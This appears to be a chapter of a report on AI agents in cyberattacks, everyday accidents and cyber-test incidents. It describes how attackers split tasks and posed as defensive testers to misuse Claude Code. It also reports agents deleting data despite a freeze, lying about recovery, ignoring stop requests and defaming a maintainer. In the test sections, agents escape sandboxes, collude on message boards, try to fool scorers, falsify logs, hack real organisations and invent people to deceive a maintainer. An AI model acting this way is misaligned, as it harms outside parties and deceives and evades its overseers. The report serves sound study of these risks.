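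The agent's goal was to break into organisations, take confidential records and turn them into money. Anthropic published a simulated version of the agent's notes, which include an instruction to move on to the next victim after finishing with one. This makes the goal open-ended, since there is always another victim.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the threats, and studied the stolen accounts to work out how much each victim could pay. It doesn't give a percentage for the agent's share of the work. Klein described Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic wrote of its summer cases that humans had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". The two descriptions are compatible only if "end-to-end" means that the agent took part in every stage, not that it ran the campaign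 alone.

Most of the ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim paid. It banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this type of activity.

This case mostly shows an agent multiplying the output of someone who already knew what to do. The same report claims that people with few technical skills used AI to develop ransomware, which is closer to AI giving novices abilities they lacked, though writing a harmful program is only one part of an attack.

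### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the campaign that later received the score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a well-resourced group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

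For each campaign, a human operator entered a target, and a scaffold built around Claude Code divided the attack into small technical tasks for several agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. Splitting up the work exploits the weakness that *Script Kiddie Uplift* measured. The operators also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. Humans made the remaining decisions at a few fixed points, where they approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In its shorter announcement of the case, Anthropic counts "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing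 the findings and approving the attack.

The agents often overstated their findings and sometimes made things up, such as by claiming to have credentials that didn't work or to have found secret information that was already public, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

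### What the sceptics objected to

The announcement called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", which many security specialists thought was an overstatement. Some of the best evidence for their view came from Anthropic. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that people had to build the scaffold, the hardest part of the system, and that the agents waited for human review before moving to the next stage. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but said it still needed a human operator, which was why Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic.

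The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. It matters what the 80–90% is a percentage of. The full report applies it to tactical work, which would leave out building the scaffold, whereas the shorter announcement applies it to "the campaign". The full report's claim is easier to defend, and it also weakens the contrast between orchestration and skill, because building the orchestration took a good deal of skill in this case.

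Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. That helps those partners, but the public still can't verify the estimate of 80–90%.

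Anthropic could have published more. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts its report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity included indicators, and it inferred from the pace and variety of the group's campaigns, and from some nonsensical decisions, that the group was using language models. This is useful evidence from outside the AI companies that attackers use models, but it doesn't show how autonomously the models acted.

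Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, raises a different doubt because the attackers seem to have got more reliable work out of Claude Code than its ordinary users do. Murray suggests that the fabricated results may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and wondered whether they wanted to be noticed.

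Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed the report as a dubious study meant to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun worked for a competitor, so his motives are open to suspicion too, and even if Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, the attack could still have happened. Anthropic did make one embarrassing error in its announcement, which first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

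### A wider range of attackers in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic cautions that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they are an even more selective sample than the 832 accounts.

In one case, a single French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. In another, criminals broke into a software provider and took the data of about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic says such criminals often set a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen credential gives access to, and let the agent keep trying until the task is complete. The operator may never understand the victim's systems. RAND similarly found that an agent needed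 almost no hacking knowledge from the people supervising it.

Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. This also makes it harder to judge from the records how much an operator already knew. The activist's campaign involved a custom scanning program and a previously undocumented weakness in a common website system. An investigator in 2020 would have attributed these to an expert, but they could now also be the work of a determined amateur who is good at delegating.

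Several of the attackers in the report used free, publicly available attack scaffolds, which reproduce much of what the espionage group had built. Orchestration, which Klein had called the hardest part, was therefore partly available to download within a year. If that continues, everyone will have it, and it will soon stop distinguishing the dangerous attackers too. Anthropic suggests that state-sponsored groups and ordinary criminals already differ mainly in intent.

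People still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. Anthropic also notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious cases, so the most autonomous attacks aren't necessarily the most harmful. Autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper, which makes more victims worth attacking.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. It says their additional safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. That may well be right, but a provider finding no misuse is weaker evidence than a test in which someone seriously tries to misuse the models.

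### An agent with 100,000 steps

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent designed to work without the human decisions as well. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that Symantec caught it with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service on the internet. The agent's software searches for such services to use as its model. It sent the decoy its complete instructions, apparently for a real model to carry out.

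The instructions gave the agent an open-ended goal. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the agent was to scan for new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps and without asking anyone for approval. That step limit is 200 times the default in OpenHands, and at ten seconds a step, a run that reached it would take more than eleven days. The unattended setting resembles Auto-GPT's continuous mode. The operators called it "Skynet", after the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

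The operators' skill is hard to judge. Someone had assembled about 74 tools, which takes some work, but Symantec found none of the techniques new. Its researchers think combining them in one self-directed agent lowers the skill other attackers would need, because an operator "can hand the model a goal and let it work".

The agent was designed to do everything after the launch, with people choosing only the goal, the tools and when to start. How well it would have done is unknown, because the honeypot never ran the tools. The honeypot also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for exposed services or trying stolen keys, so the total isn't a count of this agent's attacks.

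Its lack of supervision might matter less than it would have in the espionage campaign. Spies want specific data from a particular ministry, and a credential invented by the agent wastes their time. An agent looking for any poorly protected computer can fail to break into thousands and still make money from the few it does break into, particularly when it isn't paying for the attempts.

When an attacker runs an agent on a hijacked model, the model's owner pays for it, so the attacker avoids the cost that held back early users of Auto-GPT, at least until the owner notices the bill. The attacker can also evade account bans, the providers' usual response. Anthropic banned the accounts in both of its 2025 cases, but an attacker who uses a stranger's model server has no account to ban, and one who uses a stolen key can switch to another when the provider blocks it.

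Evidence like Symantec's contains the attacker's plan but none of the results, which is the opposite gap to a provider's records. However, it comes from outside the AI companies, as does evidence from Sysdig, another security firm. Sysdig was able to capture the complete design of a similar attack tool because the tool, like Codex, sends its full instructions to the model with every request.

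## Long runs, interruptions and accidents in ordinary use

Most people who use agents want help with everyday tasks, such as fixing a program or sorting an inbox, and are not attackers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how these people work with agents.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long each turn lasts in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts work on a user's message and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly while the number of users doubled.

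The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that users were also becoming more trusting and more ambitious. But turn length is an imperfect measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, as does an agent that shares the work among helpers.

Some published figures sound far larger because they measure something else:

| Figure | What it measures |
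|---|---|
| 45 seconds | The median Claude Code turn, by the clock |
| Over 8 hours | The time a person would need for the largest task that some Codex users requested (25.6% of individual users by May 2026) |
| About 25 hours | One uninterrupted Codex run, by the clock |
| Over 60 hours a day | The combined working time of all the agents of one very heavy user at OpenAI |

The eight-hour and sixty-hour figures come from OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). A model estimated the human working times from transcripts, and OpenAI treats them as directional rather than exact. Sixty hours fit into a day only because several agents work at once. According to Buteau's summary of the underlying paper, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on 11 June, and about two thirds of outside users never ran two sessions at the same time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues caution in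 *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that OpenAI's staff are not typical, since they know the models well and have no usage limits.

The 25-hour run was deliberate. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) describes giving Codex an empty project, full access and the job of building a design tool from scratch. Codex produced about 30,000 lines of code. A run of that length isn't a fault if the agent still has useful, permitted work to do, and a run can go badly wrong in its first minute.

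### Who interrupts whom

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approve all actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten. The interruption rate is also weak evidence of how often users should have stepped in.

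In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, some human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the stops Anthropic sampled, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Nobody checked whether it stopped at the right moments.

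Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive", the closest measure of overruns in these data. If users interrupt 5–9% of turns, they cut short roughly 1% of all turns for this reason. This estimate includes turns where the agent was only slow and excludes overruns that nobody noticed.

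### What novices get from an agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, including what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. So in a typical session, a person still mostly decides when the work is finished.

Each prompt led to about five actions in sessions with novices and twelve in sessions with experts. Novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged it successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices failed with no code written, compared with 5–7% of the others.

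RAND found that an agent could solve hacking challenges with almost no expert help, which seems to conflict with this. But those challenges had a definite end point, whereas an ordinary user has to explain what the end point is. "Novice" here also means someone unfamiliar with the subject of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert on an accounting script. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs reached verified success 29% of the time and software workers 34%, so a lack of programming experience made little difference.

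The expertise ratings need some caution because Claude inferred them from the same transcripts it used to judge success. A session that goes badly may make its user look like a novice. The study also covers only interactive sessions, so it excludes agents that run unattended, including the kind involved in two well-known accidents of 2026.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked on it for nine days and kept the app and its database of business contacts inside Replit. He then ordered a freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he told the agent not to change any code without permission, and SFist (2025) quotes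 another rule, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

The agent should have stopped making changes when it was told to freeze them, or at the latest before it ran a command that would delete live data. It deleted the database anyway. Its permissions allowed this, and evidently nothing but the instruction enforced the freeze.

The agent had already deleted the data when Lemkin returned to the project, so it was too late to stop it. Dhaka Stream puts the loss at records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the deletion was permanent. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also covers database changes, and Replit recovered the data.

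The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". It wrote this after the event, when its user wanted an explanation, so the message is poor evidence of the cause.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

OpenClaw is a free agent that can work around the clock on a user's own computer. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, asked it to look through a real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (her account is reproduced in Willison, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the scaffold summarised the record of the session, and the summary left out her instruction.

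The agent should have stopped once it had a list of suggestions, but it had permission to delete and began moving old emails to the trash in bulk. One of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue, who was watching from a phone, asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and, at 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting it and stopped it there.

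PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue saying that the word "stop" on its own would have aborted the run. OpenClaw apparently looked for a message consisting of that command alone. This rule makes some sense, since a user who writes "don't stop until you've checked every folder" doesn't want the run to end, but someone in a hurry can't be expected to know it.

OpenClaw's developers added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop commands within days, according to its release notes. The notes do not list "Stop don't do anything", and the program still requires a stop phrase to stand alone.

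PC Gamer found it odd that Yue hadn't tried "stop" on its own, and said the episode might not be real. The evidence is one person's account with screenshots. The software change at least supports the part about the stop commands, because it added two of the phrases Yue had used.

### An attack on a maintainer

The same month, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published an attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words.

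The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator had told it to find software projects, write and submit code for them, and keep checking for replies. Its personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described it as a programming god. The agent had its own accounts and could publish blog posts without anyone reading them first. It ran on an isolated virtual machine, but this offered no protection because the agent did the harm through accounts it was allowed to use.

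The agent should have dropped the matter when Shambaugh rejected the code, and arguably it should never have submitted it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (jmason, 2026) quotes Shambaugh's explanation that matplotlib requires a human in the loop who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructs the agent's activity from its public record. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The regular activity shows that software was doing the work, but someone could still have told it to retaliate. The operator denies having done so, and Shambaugh has since called the denial believable.

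If what the operator says is true, the operator had a working stop control and didn't use it. The operator says they replied only "You should act more professional" when the agent reported the negative reactions. The agent ran for six more days after publishing the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the agent's account later became inactive.

### Bills that arrive late

The evidence on runaway costs is weaker. In an unconfirmed account on Google's developer forum, *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user reports uploading one long document to a research agent with a spending cap of €1, later raised to €8. The documentation led the user to expect an answer within an hour, but reportedly the agent was stuck for 92 hours and the cap failed.

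A cap could fail in this way if it relies on billing data. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service logs a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears about a day later. A developer who sets an alert on spending may learn of a looping agent only after it has run up most of the bill. An alert on calls would come much sooner.

### Which part failed

| | Database | Inbox | Maintainer |
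|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Clear | Clear | Open-ended, with instructions that encouraged conflict |
| Permissions | Could delete live data during a freeze | Could delete emails before approval | Could publish unread posts |
| Memory | No sign that the instruction was lost | Instruction lost in a summary | No sign of a loss |
| Stop control | Nobody watching | Messages failed | Operator didn't use it |

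In each case the agent had a permission it didn't need at that moment. An agent needs only read access to suggest which emails to delete. Without the extra permission, the accident would not have happened, whatever the model's output. Better memory would probably have prevented only the inbox accident, and a better stop command would only have saved some of Yue's emails.

This doesn't prove that permissions are the weakest part of agents in general, because almost any accident requires the agent to have had permission to do the harmful thing. Users also have reasons to grant broad permissions. Yue, for example, presumably wanted the agent to delete the emails eventually.

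### Why the cases give no rate

These accidents can't show how often agents fail, since a rate needs two counts:

accident rate = runs with an accident / runs in which such an accident was possible

Published cases are a poor guide even to the first count. Yue's story probably spread because of Yue's job, and the same accident in a shopkeeper's inbox might never have become public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records the case from one news report, in an entry created almost four months later. The database also groups accidents with the same system, causes and harms under the first one reported, so the number of entries isn't the number of accidents. An AI-generated entry in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) also wrongly describes Lemkin's loss as permanent, although Replit recovered the data.

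Providers are better placed to supply the second count, but their data also has gaps. Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls from its customers' agents and classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. It doesn't know how many of those were mistakes. Outside its own products, it also can't reliably link separate calls into a single run, so it can't count its customers' runs.

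To measure the accident rate, researchers would have to define an accident in advance and draw a random sample of complete runs, including unattended ones. For each run, they would need the instructions, the permissions and some check on what happened afterwards, perhaps by asking the user a week later. The sample would also have to be large. If they examined 3,000 runs and found no accidents, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand.

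## Agents that went beyond their task in the cyber tests of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, discovered a break-in. The intruders were about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a hacking test in a sealed sandbox. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Within three weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had disclosed smaller incidents from their own tests.

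These cases are better documented than the accidents in ordinary use because investigators knew each agent's goal and could read the reasoning it wrote while it worked.

### The test and its missing safeguards

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made it clear that the agent could use only this weakness and would fail if it got the flag any other way. These tasks are almost the opposite of an open-ended objective like "find the best headphones".

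To measure the most that its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. The agents also ran without the system prompts and the second, reviewing model that OpenAI uses in its products. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than those products offer. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with reduced safeguards.

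The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. But they all downloaded software from the same internal server, and they found ways to use the server to exchange messages and get online.

### Ten weeks of warnings

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training, agents that lacked a file they needed tried to get online, then left notes for one another on the server | |
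| 26 May | Agents got online through the server | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the notes and the internet |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the server | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from agents brought the server down | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
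| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and got online again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the tests and disclosed the incident |

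By 27 June, responders had traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and seen that its agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A hacking test can set off security alarms even when it goes as planned, which may be why this alert didn't seem urgent. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

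Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, which took more than a week to learn that its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. An alert on 19 July concerned a separate break-in within OpenAI. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

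The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the only customer assets the agents accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, stored in five datasets.

Very little of this activity ended because the agents sent their own stop signals. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By then, all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had also stopped. METR thinks an outside process probably killed these runs but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face blocked the remaining agents the next day. One of them mistook the resulting error for a sign that the service was overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered.

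### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Suppose, for illustration, that the board covered 200 tasks. Then 186 of them would be among the 198 unsolved tasks and 14 among the other 700, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up. (The ratio is the same for any total.)

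Whether agents solved a task doesn't show whether it can be solved as specified. The benchmark's own estimate is that in 30–40% of the tasks, the program can't be exploited through the specified weakness. That is well above the 22% of tasks left unsolved, perhaps because agents "solved" some impossible tasks by another route.

OpenAI also found that agents working at higher reasoning effort took part in the message board more often. Its explanation is that the models rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they worked, the more they turned to methods outside the rules.

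Running time alone could also explain both findings. An agent stops when it solves its task, so the agents still running after many hours are mostly those with unsolvable tasks and large budgets. They have more time to come across a message board, even if they are no more willing to break rules than they were at the start. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring participation per hour of work. Under either explanation, an agent that had stopped when it got stuck would not have gone on to participate.

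Some of the agents knew they were stuck. After probing the shared server for seven hours, the agent that started the main board concluded that its specified weakness could not reveal the flag. In the tests of impossible tasks described earlier, agents often failed to notice the problem. This agent noticed it but kept going and asked other agents for help, much like the DMAIC-Bench agents that reported a failed check and ran the analysis anyway. Stopping to report that the task was impossible would have been reasonable, but the report would presumably have scored nothing.

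### How 1,200 agents came to work together

METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and METR counts about 1,200 that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

Within four hours, the agents had a method for working out the flag in any of their tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any of them could have submitted the flag and received full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also check the record of the run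 and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent the following days trying to fool this nonexistent check.

These agents had an answer that would have passed, but they kept working because it might not be accepted. This is a little like Bostrom's paperclip agent, which endlessly recounts its paperclips to make sure it has made the right number.

The comparison is imperfect because some of the agents ended their own runs early, or did things likely to ruin their own tasks, to give the others information about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this unless it had already lost its chance of succeeding. Several of these agents did believe they had lost theirs, because they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent that had seen the worked-out flag. Others described their actions as altruistic.

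Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined the attack. Peer pressure may have contributed, as one agent justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". The agents were also already cheating together on a forbidden message board, so they may have been more willing than most to break another rule. The research model's training in teamwork probably contributed as well.

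Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and this occasionally affected what they did. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

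### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's account, they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It bases this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, many of which gave several reasons:

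| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30.

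The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both describe reward hacking. Records of earlier attempts could contain both answers and clues about the scorer, and METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, METR's account fits the rest of the evidence better, because agents that can work out any flag have little need to steal one. The difference matters for prevention, because a developer who took every answer key off the internet would have removed only part of what attracted the agents.

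METR's figures on motive are among the weakest in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications closely. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The investigators' access was also limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. The roughly 285 transcripts available on their second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set on the third. At least 96 transcripts contain entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified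 entries METR found were all small and obvious tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions hid nothing else important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting decisions, but says it did not affect its conclusions. The counts of agents and messages come from nearly complete records and are probably about right.

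### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so these agents didn't have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs.

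In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. The agent MJ Rathbun had also pressured a maintainer that February, but only after a rejection, whereas the Mythos 5 agent used deception to complete its task.

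According to AISI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in one run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts, material and offers of help that one agent had left behind. If they had been independent, and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to going beyond their task, a gap of this size would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so the number of actions is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs. Mythos 5 was probably worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on this challenge, but 21% is not a good estimate of how it would behave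 elsewhere.

AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent, the challenge was hard, the agents had open access to the internet, and no monitor watched the test as it ran. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or not to deceive people, because AISI had thought models with alignment training didn't need telling. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge.

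That last cause resembles OpenAI's impossible tasks, but it doesn't explain every run. In some, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went out of bounds.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines, a much faster response than OpenAI's. However, the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

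### Three Claude models on the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in six runs. All three involved tests by Irregular, an outside partner. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

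A different model was responsible for each incident, and each reacted differently to signs that its target was real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four runs. In all four, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it obtained there to go further into that company's systems. Early in the run, its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
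- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test, and it stopped.

Anthropic cautiously suggests that its more advanced models may respond better, but the three cases differ in almost every respect, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The model that stopped also did so only after attacking a real company.

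Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is hard to compare with AISI's 10 in 122. AISI ran one difficult challenge with internet access, while Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test, most of them run without it. Such runs can also go unnoticed: the earliest incident dates from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

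Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a similar case soon followed at OpenAI. Somebody had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access in an Irregular test, and the models broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name. That two companies' models made the same mistake suggests a problem with the test.

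Anthropic at first also described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed operational security but also identified two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model seems to interpret new evidence so that it can keep a convenient belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do real harm for the sake of a narrow task.

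### Searches that turned into hacking

In September, news organisations reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted US government websites. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, lists the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the financial regulator) and the Department of Education as targets during OpenAI's testing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, says the agents accessed data at the Census Bureau and the SEC but only tried to hack the Department of Education's website.

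Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) says that these agents were prompted to do simple data retrieval, so they were apparently not taking hacking tests. It quotes a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's AI broke into or tried to break into government and university websites without being told to.

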